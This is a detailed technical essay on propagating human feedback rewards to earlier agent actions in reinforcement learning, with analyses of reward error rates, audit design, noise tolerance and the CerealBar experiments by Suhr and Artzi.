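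A person's standards are unlikely to change much within eight actions, so drift does little harm to the copying itself when the horizon is short. COACH's slow trace is more vulnerable to drift because its half-life is almost four minutes. Drift mainly causes problems later, when training combines rewards from the whole session. The same action in the same situation may then have a +1 from the first minute and a −1 from the tenth.

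Pref-GUIDE's remedy is to keep only comparisons between clips that the person rated at about the same time:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare all 45 pairs of clips in that window, and label the one with the higher rating as preferred.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, label the pair as equal.
4. Move the window along and repeat.

Suppose a participant rates three clips at 0.62, 0.58 and 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The margin is 0.1, so the first two count as equal and both beat the third. If the participant had become stricter and given 0.12, 0.08 and −0.30 instead, the comparisons would be exactly the same. A model then learns a reward r for each clip such that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

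P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The drawback of comparisons is that they discard the overall level of the ratings. Five seconds of uniformly terrible or uniformly excellent play produces only ties.

Ji and Chen also combined different people's judgements by training a separate reward model for each of the 50 participants and having every model vote on which clip in a pair was better. They averaged and rescaled the votes and used the results as labels for a final model, so a narrow majority counted for less than a unanimous vote.

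The researchers tested these models after the human feedback had ended. Participants had guided each agent for 5 minutes in bowling or 10 minutes in a maze game, and the agents then trained for another 15 or 50 minutes on rewards from a model. The baseline was GUIDE's model, which predicts the ratings directly.

| Feedback used | Comparisons from one person | Comparisons with voting |
|---|---|---|
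| 15 participants with the best cognitive test scores | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Best in all three games |
| All 50 participants | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure | Best in all three games |

In the two maze games, voting even beat expert-designed rewards based on distances and the area explored. Removing either the five-second window or the 5% margin from the single-person version noticeably reduced performance. In bowling, but not in the maze games, training one model on everyone's pooled comparisons worked better than voting.

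Ji and Chen found that each group of participants contributed to the winning votes roughly in proportion to its size. The 15 participants with the lowest test scores made up 30% of all participants and supplied 29% to 30% of these votes. Voting therefore more likely worked by cancelling out individual errors than by outvoting the weaker participants. If each of 50 models were right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. Voting cannot correct an error that most people share, such as the tendency Parakh and Feigh found to change the attack after a loss.

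Pref-GUIDE would be harder to use with two buttons. If actions last 0.7 seconds, a five-second window covers about seven, and a comparison needs at least one "good" and one "bad" in the window. In the last CerealBar round, 60.3% of actions had positive feedback and 4.7% had negative. At those rates, fewer than three windows in ten would contain both, even if the negative feedback were spread evenly. The rest would produce only ties or no comparisons.

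### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

A procedure can keep a doubtful reward but let it change the agent less, rather than block it entirely. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) applies this idea to a system that stores past bug fixes and suggests them to an AI agent writing code. Evidence that a suggestion helped may arrive much later, when the agent records a fix that works, so the system has to decide which earlier suggestion to credit.

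It gives each link a confidence κ. If the record names the suggestion explicitly, κ is 1. If the system has to infer the link from a compatible recent event, κ is 0.75, and if it finds no suitable event, κ is 0. A verified fix has a reward r of +1 and a misleading suggestion −1, with smaller values for weaker evidence. For each feature of a suggestion, such as how well its file path matches, the system keeps two running totals:

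A ← A + κφ²

b ← b + κrφ

Here φ is the feature's value, and b/A is the system's estimate of how much the feature predicts success. The system makes no update when κ = 0. It also makes no update when someone labels a suggestion as neutral, so a lack of judgement doesn't count as a bad result.

Iscan's tests don't show whether the confidence values help. The full system and a version with fixed rules both made the expected decision in 80.0% of 200 test cases. The learned part only recorded its recommendations and did not affect the decisions, and Iscan did not test the delayed links separately. Iscan appears to have chosen the 0.75 without basing it on a measurement. Iscan also describes the linking as an approximation that may still credit the wrong suggestion.

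For the next-reward rule, a designer could derive the weights from hand-checked data. If a copied reward has the right sign with probability s, it is right on balance by

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

which makes a natural weight. A copied reward that is always right keeps its full weight, one that is right 75% of the time gets half, and one that is right half the time gets none. Praise and blame need separate weights. In the ten-action example, all three copied "good" rewards were right, but only one of the four copied "bad" rewards was. If further checks confirmed that blame was wrong more often than right, the best course would be to stop copying it.

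Deep COACH's decay gives an action one step before the judged one a weight of 0.35. Under the same formula, that weight would be right if copied rewards were correct 67.5% of the time at that distance. The next-reward rule gives full weight for eight steps, which would be right only if copied rewards were never wrong.

Weighting feedback by confidence works less well against a mistake that keeps recurring. Suppose Iscan's system starts with A = 1 and b = 0 for a feature whose value is always 1, then receives undeserved rewards of −1. After the first reward, the estimate is −0.50 with full confidence and −0.43 with a confidence of 0.75. After twenty, the estimates are −0.95 and −0.94, respectively. A lower weight only delays the damage if the same correct action keeps being blamed for the mistake that follows it, so a designer who finds this pattern should block the blame from reaching that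 action.

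## Measuring the reward error rate

Blocking rules and weights both depend on knowing how often rewards are wrong, which requires someone to watch recordings and judge the actions. Suhr and Artzi did this by annotating the actions and feedback from 100 randomly chosen instructions. They found an error rate of about 7.0%, which they say did not rise as coverage went from 63.1% to 82.2%. If propagated rewards were as accurate as direct ones, the next-reward rule gave the agent 30% more training data with no loss of quality.

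### What the CerealBar audit leaves open

Suhr and Artzi describe the audit in one sentence and a footnote. They don't give the number of actions, a margin of error, or separate error rates for direct and propagated rewards. They also don't say how many people judged the actions, which rounds the instructions came from, or what counted as an error. The definition matters because many actions are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A judge who accepts any step that could still lead to the card will find fewer errors than one who expects the shortest route.

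In a separate check of whether the follower had carried out whole instructions, three workers judged about 20% of the sample and disagreed on only 3.6% of that subset. Agreement on single turns would probably be lower.

Suhr and Artzi also changed two things at once. The safeguards removed some direct rewards that were likely to be wrong, which should have lowered the error rate, but copying rewards to earlier actions may have raised it, and the total would have stayed the same if these effects cancelled out. The measured rate may also be too low if they audited instructions they had used to develop the safeguards.

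Suhr and Artzi do not estimate the error rate of propagated rewards, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the safeguards removed no direct rewards, propagated rewards made up 19.1 of every 82.2 rewards, or about 23%. The overall error rate is then

0.77 × (error rate of direct rewards) + 0.23 × (error rate of propagated rewards)

If 7.0% of direct rewards and 15% of propagated rewards were wrong, the overall error rate would be only about 8.9%, less than two percentage points above the rate for direct rewards.

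An audit of 100 instructions would struggle to detect such a small rise. For n independent rewards with error rate e, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( e(1 − e) / n )

With 1,000 rewards and an error rate of 7%, the margin of error is ±1.6 points. The audit probably covered fewer rewards, because 100 instructions averaging 8.5 actions would contain about 700 at 82.2% coverage. The margin would then be ±1.9 points.

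The true margin is wider still, because errors cluster within instructions. One ambiguous instruction or one mistaken press can cause several wrong rewards. If each instruction has m rewards and errors within an instruction have correlation ρ, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With seven rewards per instruction and a guessed correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about ±3.2 points.

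The comparison would be more precise if Suhr and Artzi checked the same instructions with and without propagation, since most direct rewards would then count toward both error rates. If the overall error rate stayed at 7.0%, about 7% of the propagated rewards in the sample would be wrong too. But the sample would contain only about 160 propagated rewards, many of them copied from the same press, so the true rate could easily exceed 10%. And if the safeguards had reduced the error rate of the remaining direct rewards to 5%, an unchanged overall rate would mean that nearly 14% of the propagated rewards were wrong.

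### Wrong praise and wrong blame

A single error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake is common. In the last CerealBar round, about 7% of the feedback was negative. If the follower was wrong about that often, a rule that gave +1 to every action would have had an error rate of about 7%. Its coverage would have been 100%, but the rewards would not have helped the agent tell right actions from wrong ones.

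Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a measure that exposes such a rule, called Youden's index:

J = (share of right actions that get praise) − (share of wrong actions that get praise)

Perfect rewards give J = 1, and praising everything gives J = 0. Rad and colleagues studied language models trained to write programs using rewards from an unreliable checker. In their analysis, wrong answers disappear during training if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same turning point. When J is positive, reward errors mainly slow learning.

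The next table shows how much J can vary at the same error rate. It assumes 1,000 rewarded actions, 900 right and 100 wrong, and 70 rewards with the wrong sign.

| Where the 70 errors fall | Right actions praised | Wrong actions praised | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on right actions | 92% | 0% | 0.92 |
| On both, in proportion | 93% | 7% | 0.86 |
| All on wrong actions | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

In the ten-action example, the next-reward rule assigns praise to four of the seven right actions and neither of the two wrong ones, so J is 0.57 although a third of the rewards are wrong. Praising all nine of those actions would lower the error rate, with only two wrong rewards, but J would be zero because the rule would not distinguish right actions from wrong ones.

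Rad and colleagues analysed a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. CerealBar training does not do this, but J should matter there too. If the actions come from the agent's current policy, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The average update depends on the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong actions, which is 2J when the rewards are +1 and −1. Suhr and Artzi also train on older data, so this is an approximation for their method.

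A result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) fits this account. The researchers trained a model to write short Python programs, using a second language model as a judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the researchers ran the tests instead. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its best score was 0.704. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs accepted by the 4-billion-parameter judge were correct. Plesner and colleagues warn that this gap in the judges' accuracy may partly reflect the weaker programs the smaller judge was scoring, and they ran each judge only once.

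### A better audit

An audit of propagated rewards could work as follows:

1. Finish the propagation rule and safeguards, then sample only from games played afterwards.
2. Sample direct and propagated rewards separately. Split the propagated ones by sign and by distance, for example one step, two or three steps, and four to eight steps.
3. Have two people judge each action without seeing the feedback or the reward, and a third settle disagreements.
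4. Weight each group's error rate by its share of the training data to get the overall rate.
5. To find the margin of error, draw whole instructions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and recalculate the rates. Repeat this at least a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

Step 5 keeps related errors together, so the margin reflects the clustering. Another option is to judge at most one reward per instruction, which removes most of the problem but requires more instructions.

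Measuring an error rate near 15% to within 5 points takes about 200 independent rewards in each group. That number is hardest to reach for propagated −1s. If copied rewards have the same mix of praise and blame as direct feedback, 100 CerealBar instructions contain only about 11 to 30 of them. If 6 out of 20 were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The auditor therefore has to search for propagated −1s specifically instead of relying on a random sample. The data from the longer CerealBar experiment would contain plenty.

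*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Zhu and Kang examined answers to mathematics problems that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect. In a first sample of 20, 8 answers (40%) were correct, but their check of the whole set removed only 16.4%. After improving the checking procedure, they found no errors in a new sample of 100, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence (0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). For a second dataset, of database queries, one author corrected each item, another verified the correction, and a third settled disagreements.

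Researchers can also test a propagation rule cheaply on actions that already have direct rewards. They hide one of these rewards, let the rule fill the gap from the next press, and compare the two. This gives thousands of comparisons without hand-checking. Direct rewards are sometimes wrong too, so the rate of disagreement, D, needs a correction. If direct rewards have an error rate d, and the two kinds of error are independent, the error rate of the copied rewards is

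(D − d) / (1 − 2d)

With 20% disagreement and 7% errors in direct rewards, the estimated error rate for propagated rewards is about 15%. But people may respond to some actions because they differ from those around them, which would make propagation look worse in this test than it is. The errors may also not be independent, since a leader who misunderstands a situation may misjudge two neighbouring actions in the same way. The test is best for comparing horizons or safeguards, with a smaller hand-checked sample to estimate the overall error rate.

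### How much random error is tolerable

Suppose that each reward has the wrong sign with probability e, regardless of the action. An action that deserves a reward r then receives on average

(1 − e)r + e(−r) = (1 − 2e)r

At an error rate of 7%, the average signal shrinks to 86% of its full size. At 15% it shrinks to 70%, and at 50% it shrinks to zero.

A wrong reward changes the policy as much as a correct one, so the noise does not shrink in the same way. With n independent rewards and error rate e, the total signal grows as n(1 − 2e) and the noise roughly as √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to √n × (1 − 2e). Adding propagated rewards increases n but may also increase e.

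Per 100 CerealBar actions, direct rewards alone give a ratio of √63.1 × 0.86 = 6.83. If p is the error rate of the 19.1 propagated rewards, the ratio with both kinds is

(63.1 × 0.86 + 19.1 × (1 − 2p)) / √82.2

This falls to 6.83 when p is about 0.30. The propagated rewards help on average below that rate, but above it the agent would learn better without them. The next table shows the effect as a change in the amount of direct feedback.

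| Error rate of propagated rewards | Overall error rate | Equivalent change in direct feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7.0% | +30% |
| 15% | 8.9% | +19% |
| 30% | 12.3% | 0 |
| 40% | 14.7% | −12% |
| 50% | 17.0% | −23% |

If errors are random, the uncertainty in Suhr and Artzi's audit matters little, because propagated rewards that were wrong 15% of the time would still provide more than half the benefit of perfectly matched ones. But the calculation assumes that an unrewarded action is as informative as a rewarded one. If leaders mostly stay silent when the follower is doing something it has already mastered, the follower will learn less from the extra rewards than the table suggests.

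The 30% limit applies only when propagated rewards count as much as direct ones. If training weights each kind by 1 − 2e (the same as the 2s − 1 weight described earlier), where e is that kind's error rate, propagated rewards add some benefit at any error rate below 50%. At 30%, they would add the equivalent of about 7% more direct feedback, rather than nothing.

The break-even error rate also depends on how much feedback the person gives. For a user who comments on a random 10% of actions, the next-reward rule would raise coverage to about 61%, and the break-even error rate would be about 38%. It is higher because a person who gives little feedback has more to gain from extra rewards, even poor ones. However, each press would be copied to about five earlier actions, so if the press was a mistake, the copies would tend to be wrong too. The formula assumes independent errors, so the real break-even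 rate for this user is lower.

### Simulated teachers with known error rates

Researchers can test such predictions with a simulated teacher, a program that knows the right action and gives wrong feedback at a chosen rate. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) used one to train a simulated robot on two tasks, sorting objects by appearance and finding its way through a maze. The teacher gave feedback on every action, with a fixed chance of error each time. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of 1,000 training sessions to succeed, and the increase over perfect feedback. The last column gives the increase expected from the signal-to-noise formula, 1/(1 − 2e)².

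| Wrong feedback | Sorting | Maze | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | none |
| 10% | 892 (1.8 times) | 871 (2.2 times) | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 4,065 (8.1 times) | 5,681 (14.5 times) | 6.3 times |
| 50% | never | never | never |

The formula predicts the overall pattern but underestimates the harm from reward errors, especially in the maze. Part of the reason may be that these figures describe the slowest sessions, where bad luck has the most effect. A robot that has learned something wrong also wastes steps wandering. A designer should therefore treat the 30% break-even rate as an upper limit and aim well below it.

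Missing feedback did more damage than wrong feedback in these simulations. When the teacher was always right but 10% of the feedback was missing, 784 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never succeeded. With 30% missing, none succeeded. By contrast, 10% wrong feedback less than doubled the training time for sorting. This difference seems to be a strong argument for propagation.

But the two conditions also seem to have differed in whether later feedback could help. Najar and colleagues left out feedback for a subset of situation-action pairs, which suggests that the robot never got feedback on those actions. They drew new errors at every step, so later feedback could correct earlier errors. CerealBar's gaps are less likely to last because another leader may comment on a similar action in another game. When the robots also learned from the task's own reward, they could overcome most gaps, and only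 58 sorting sessions failed with 10% of the feedback missing.

Arakawa and colleagues varied how often their simulated observer gave feedback, and all their learners did worse with less of it, especially Deep TAMER, which relied on feedback alone. They did not set an error rate in these simulations, but they also trained a real robot car with feedback from a person's face. A camera system treated a happy expression as "good" and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as "bad". It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to get through a maze. The demonstration had no error-free comparison, and the car used DQN-TAMER, which also learns from the maze's own reward. If the errors were random, the formula implies that the car needed about twice as much feedback as it would have without errors.

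Filtering out suspicious feedback can help to some extent. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adds such a filter to a COACH-based method and tests it with simulated binary feedback. In a pole-balancing task with 30% wrong feedback, 25 pieces of feedback were enough for the filter's initial training if it kept learning afterwards. The share of correct labels then rose to 95%. With 40% wrong feedback and no continued learning, 30 pieces were not enough for full performance, but 40 were.

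Simulations can make feedback look more reliable than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), learning slowed as random ratings replaced a growing share of the true ones. But a random rating is sometimes right by chance, so with two buttons, replacing 10% of presses at random would flip only 5% of all presses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates errors by shifting ratings slightly, and warns that this may underestimate real mistakes such as misclicks.

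*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) combines several faults in one simulated teacher, which makes it a better starting point for testing propagation. The teacher makes mistakes on 10% of judgements and skips 10% in the milder of two settings, and makes mistakes on 20% and skips 25% in the harsher one. It also gives earlier steps less weight when judging a stretch of behaviour, by a factor of 0.90 or 0.85. If the factor applies at each step, an action eight steps back has 27% of the weight of the latest one in the harsher setting. The next-reward rule would copy the teacher's verdict to that action at full strength. A test of propagation would also need a teacher that waits for mistakes to become visible.

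### Errors that keep recurring

The break-even calculation fails when errors are systematic. Random errors shrink the average reward for every kind of action by the same proportion, so right actions still earn more than wrong ones on average. If errors concentrate on one kind of action, its average reward can have the wrong sign, and more data will only reinforce the mistake.

For example, suppose that 15% of propagated rewards are wrong, well below the 30% limit. One in ten propagated rewards goes to a correct action just before a mistake, and 90% of these are wrong because the penalty for the mistake propagates too far back. The other propagated rewards are wrong less than 7% of the time. Correct actions before a mistake then have an average propagated reward of −0.8, so the agent learns to avoid them. Direct feedback on the same kind of action can outweigh this only if it makes up about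 half or more of the rewards for such actions.

The difference between random and recurring errors helps explain why two studies from 2026 reach such different conclusions. Plesner and colleagues found that a language model learning to program could tolerate a lot of noise. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the researchers reversed the test results for the whole group with a set probability. At rates up to 20%, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct results. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and fell substantially from 40% upwards. The margins of error were wide, and the true loss at 20% noise could have been 2.9 points. At 10% noise, reversing the results of individual answers did more harm (best score 0.864) than reversing those of whole groups (0.891). Most of the comparisons between types of noise used only one or two training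 runs.

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, whereas Zhu and Kang kept the same wrong answer for a problem throughout training. Zhu and Kang also used plausible wrong answers that a language model had produced. With 10% of the answer keys wrong, accuracy on a mathematics test was 1.5% lower than with clean data. With all of them wrong, it was about 9% lower, and the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

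Zhu and Kang found a similar effect with human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The annotators wrote reference answers at their own pace, so we can infer little from their error rate about how often someone presses the wrong button during a game. But the results show that human errors can persist through training instead of averaging out.

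CerealBar falls between the two studies. Its wrong rewards stay in the training data, but random errors can average out against correct rewards for similar actions in other games. If the correct steps before a wrong turn regularly receive negative rewards, those errors cannot average out because similar actions have the same error.

Filters may also miss errors that follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from comparisons between pairs of movements, with 10% to 40% of the comparisons wrong. In some tests the errors were random, and in others they depended on the movements, for example by being more likely when two movements were similar. A leading method for filtering out wrong comparisons did much worse with some of the patterned errors than with random ones, and methods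 without a filter did better than it in most settings with patterned errors. In a walking task, however, the filter did slightly better with errors linked to the force of the movements than with random ones.

*Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in a system designed to learn from live human feedback. The system's filter is tuned for symmetric errors and may not handle biased or context-dependent ones. The system also does not support delayed responses or partial credit, which are central to propagation.

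If an audit measures wrong praise and wrong blame separately, a designer can try to correct the rewards instead of filtering them. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work showing that known error rates are enough to construct rewards that are right on average. Let a be the share of right actions that get blame, and b the share of wrong actions that get praise. The corrected rewards are then

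praise: (1 − b + a) / (1 − a − b)

blame: −(1 − a + b) / (1 − a − b)

The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero. If 2% of right actions get blame and 40% of wrong actions get praise, praise becomes +1.07 and blame becomes −2.38, with blame counting for more because it is rarer than it should be.

This correction works only if the error rates are the same for every kind of action. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction that assumes independent errors, and it did no better than ordinary training when half of the answers were wrong. For propagated rewards, the correction could make things worse. If correct actions just before a mistake regularly get undeserved blame, multiplying all blame by 2.38 would increase that error too. A designer would need separate error rates for those actions.

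## Training on propagated rewards and testing whether they help

A reward error rate measures errors in the training data, not how well the trained agent performs. Testing whether propagation helps requires training one agent with it and one without, then letting people use both. Suhr and Artzi did this with live players and found that propagation gave a small early advantage that soon disappeared.

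### The training step

After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi train the follower to maximise its expected immediate reward. Suppose it took action a in situation s while carrying out instruction x, and the action has reward r. Training then moves the policy's internal settings θ in the direction

Δ = c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, s; θ)

The factor c corrects for the age of the data:

c = min(1, π(a | x, s; θ) / π(a | x, s; θ′))

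Here θ′ stands for the parameters of the agent that played the game, so the ratio is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the game was played, as in Deep COACH. The training data also includes 8,790 instructions that people carried out in the 2019 games. Every action they took to carry out those instructions counts as +1, with c = 1.

Suhr and Artzi chose this objective because it needs fewer examples than methods that maximise total reward. It also resembles ordinary supervised learning, which makes training more stable and predictable.

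### What the probability ratio does

The ratio matters most for negative rewards. Suppose the follower chose one of two possible actions with probability 0.5, and the leader punished that choice. If the follower's current probability of choosing that action is p, each pass over this example lowers its preference for the action in proportion to c(1 − p).

| Current probability of the punished action | c | Push without c | Push with c |
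|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Without c, training pushes hardest against a punished action when the agent has already almost stopped choosing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that the objective can improve without limit as the probability of a single punished response approaches zero, so training keeps driving the model's parameters to extremes until its behaviour breaks down. An agent that trains only on fresh data mostly avoids this problem because actions it has nearly abandoned seldom appear in that data, but CerealBar's stored data keeps them indefinitely.

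The cap at 1 keeps praised actions from counting for more as the agent learns them better. If the probability of a praised action rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the ratio would be 1.8 without the cap. Suhr and Artzi used the cap to avoid overfitting to positive examples.

The ratio also has a drawback, because it gives little weight to praise for actions that the agent in training is unlikely to choose. Le Roux and colleagues therefore use it only for negative examples and give positive ones full weight. This may matter for CerealBar, where training restarts from an untrained network after every round. If that network gives each of the five actions a probability of about 0.2, an action that the deployed agent chose with probability 0.9 starts with c = 0.22. Demonstrations always have full weight, so they probably dominate early training, with praise gaining influence as the new agent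 becomes more likely to choose the praised actions.

If a correct action receives a copied −1, c keeps training from penalizing it indefinitely. But as the action becomes less likely, c also reduces the weight of any positive reward for it elsewhere in the data.

More recently, in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on an arithmetic puzzle and found that removing the ratio as a weight had little effect on stability. Stability usually depended on clipping, a separate rule that ignores examples once the policy has moved too far from the one that produced them. However, they collected new answers after every two updates, so their data was never far out of date. CerealBar's last agent trained on feedback from ten earlier agents, which is closer to the situation that Le Roux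 and colleagues studied.

### Why propagation is separate from discounting

Suhr and Artzi propagate rewards before training and then set the discount factor to zero. Using both propagation and discounting would count the same press repeatedly. In the ten-action example, the next-reward rule gives +1 to actions 1 to 4 and −1 to actions 5 to 9. If training then added later rewards to each action's own reward with a discount factor of 0.9, action 5 would receive −4.10 from one press of "bad". Action 4 would receive −2.69, even though the leader had pressed "good" on it.

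Keeping the two apart also makes the heuristic easy to test. A researcher can switch propagation off and leave the learning step unchanged.

### Eleven rounds of games

The longer experiment ran for eleven rounds and 46,573 instructions and used propagation throughout. After each round, workers watched replays of 800 instructions and judged whether the follower had carried them out correctly. Suhr and Artzi counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points per game. Progress began to level off after the sixth round, and Suhr and Artzi suspect this reflects the limits of their model.

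Leaders were also learning how to work with the follower. For example, the share of instructions that named exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. To separate this from improvement in the agent, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents side by side for another 571 games, without telling leaders which one they had. The first agent now reached 70.4%, up from 66.7%, and the last reached 83.6%. The leaders' adaptation therefore explains 3.7 of the 16.9 points gained, or roughly 20%.

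The agent also improved when tested on recorded instructions from the 2019 games, where the wording could not adapt to the agent. Its score on a stricter measure, which penalizes stopping in the wrong place, rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

These results show that the whole procedure works, but they don't isolate the effect of propagation, because every agent after the first trained on propagated rewards. Of the seven kinds of error that workers recorded, only inefficient routes did not become rarer. Propagation could have contributed, since copying a "good" from the end of a detour to earlier actions also rewards the wasted steps. But if leaders didn't punish detours, training on direct rewards alone would have had the same weakness.

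### Agents with and without propagation

Suhr and Artzi then compared five versions of the agent, each of which played 200 games per round.

| Version | How it differed |
|---|---|
| Propagation | Same procedure as in the longer experiment |
| Direct rewards only | No propagation and no safeguards against noisy feedback |
| No negative feedback | Deleted all "bad" presses and reboots, then propagated the praise |
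| Fewer demonstrations | Started from 2,114 demonstrated instructions instead of 8,790 |
| Demonstrations only | Added more games between people each round instead of feedback |

The last version ran for three rounds because demonstrations were limited, and the others ran for five. Each leader cycled through the versions in their own random order. Four of the versions began as the same agent, with an accuracy of 70.6%, so they could differ only from the second round on.

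In round 3, the version with propagation reached 80.3% ± 1.0 and the version with only direct rewards reached 78.1% ± 1.0, but the second version quickly caught up. Suhr and Artzi concluded that filling gaps with heuristics had less effect than their early trials had suggested. The main benefit was a slightly better follower for leaders for a short time.

Even this small difference may not come from propagation. The direct-reward version also lacked the safeguards, so some of the 2.2 points may come from deleting doubtful feedback after card mistakes. A version with the safeguards but no propagation would have separated the two effects.

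The difference could also be due to chance. Suhr and Artzi call it significant, but they don't state the confidence level of their margins. In the longer experiment, their margins were close to one standard error for 800 judged instructions, about half the width of a 95% margin. If the margins here are also close to one standard error, chance would produce a gap of at least this size about 12% of the time. Round 3 was also only one of four rounds in which a gap could have appeared.

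### The cost of discarding negative feedback

Discarding negative feedback made a larger difference. In round 4, the version without negative feedback reached 76.8% ± 1.0, compared with 81.0% ± 0.9 for the version with propagation. Even if those margins are single standard errors, the 4.2-point gap is about three times its standard error. The version without negative feedback also drew less praise, more blame and more reboots.

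According to Le Roux and colleagues, training only on successes is stable, but it keeps a model close to what it already does and wastes failed attempts. In CerealBar, an agent trained without negative rewards can unlearn a wrong turn only by learning to prefer a different action.

The order of the steps may have made the loss worse. Suhr and Artzi deleted the negative feedback before propagating the positive feedback. Actions that the leader had punished therefore had no reward, and the next-reward rule could give them a positive one. Suppose the leader punishes a wrong turn and then praises the follower two steps later for turning back. The full procedure trains the wrong turn with −1, while the positive-only version trains it with +1.

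Some of the 4.2 points may therefore come from praising wrong actions, not just from losing negative feedback. A useful further comparison would discard negative feedback but leave the punished actions unrewarded. An interface with only a "good" button could not do this, because actions that users would have punished would look the same as any others that drew no response. Copying praise would be riskier with that interface than in CerealBar, where pressing "bad" prevents praise from being copied to that action.

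### Why the gain was small

Suhr and Artzi don't explain why propagation added so little, but their figures allow some conjectures.

Propagated rewards made up an estimated 8% of the training data by round 3. This estimate assumes that the 200 games per round were typical of the longer experiment and that instructions averaged 8.5 actions, as in the 2019 games. Two rounds would then contain about 47,000 actions. At the reported coverage, about 30,000 of these would have a direct reward and 9,000 a propagated one. The demonstrations supplied roughly another 75,000 examples.

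The measured gain is also close to what this much extra feedback should produce. The direct-reward version improved by 7.5 points over its first two rounds of feedback, or 3.75 points per round. Propagation increased the number of rewards by 30%, which over two rounds equals 0.6 of a round of extra feedback. At the same rate of learning, that would add about 2.2 points. The match is partly luck, because learning usually slows as data accumulates. Still, it suggests the propagated rewards may have been reasonably good but too few to matter much.

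A ceiling would explain why the advantage disappeared. Both versions were near 80% by round 3, and the longer experiment reached only 82.1% after eleven rounds. If the model could not go much higher, extra rewards could only help it reach that level sooner.

Many of the propagated rewards may also have taught the agent little. The follower consisted of ten networks that voted on each action. Under the voting formula, the follower took the preferred action 99.98% of the time when all ten agreed and about 87.5% of the time when they split six to four. Most recorded actions were therefore already favoured by the networks. Propagating positive feedback to such actions mainly reinforces what the agent already does, especially when the demonstrations teach the same behaviour.

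The version trained on fewer demonstrations would have been a better test for a large effect, because its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% over the five rounds and stayed well below the apparent ceiling. By the same estimate, propagated rewards made up about 16% of its data by round 3. But no matching version was trained on direct rewards alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to propagation. A weak follower also receives more negative feedback, which is less safe to copy to earlier actions than positive feedback.

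Propagation may also matter more for people who give less feedback than the CerealBar workers, who were told to respond to more than 75% of instructions. Researchers could explore this without collecting new data by deleting most of the feedback presses from the recordings that Suhr and Artzi released, then retraining with and without propagation. Deleting presses at random would overstate how well the heuristic works, because real silences come in runs and depend on what the agent is doing.

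The model also limits how far the result applies to current agents. It was small even for 2022 and learned its word representations from scratch instead of using a pretrained language model. Suhr and Artzi expected more modern designs to improve more consistently. A pretrained agent might need fewer examples, making propagation less useful, or it might be able to reach higher performance, so that extra rewards would help for longer. The study can't show which effect would be stronger. All 108 workers lived in mainly English-speaking places and played the same game.

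### Shuffling credit between actions

Even a clear gain would not prove that propagated rewards reach the right actions, because the agent might benefit just from having more rewards. Researchers who train language-model agents test this by assigning the same amounts of credit to randomly chosen actions and training again. If the agent does just as well with the shuffled credit, matching credit to actions has contributed nothing.

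Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, applied the test to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They knew which passages contained the evidence needed to answer each training question. An agent made five attempts at each question, and each search earned credit according to whether it found more new evidence than the other attempts did at the same step. In the shuffled version, they moved these credits at random between attempts. They measured F1, a score out of 100 for how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, on 3,197 test questions.

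| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Credit for evidence, shuffled | 52.22 |
| Credit for evidence, aligned | 54.34 |
| Credit for retrieving the answer text, shuffled | 50.39 |
| Credit for retrieving the answer text, aligned | 53.51 |

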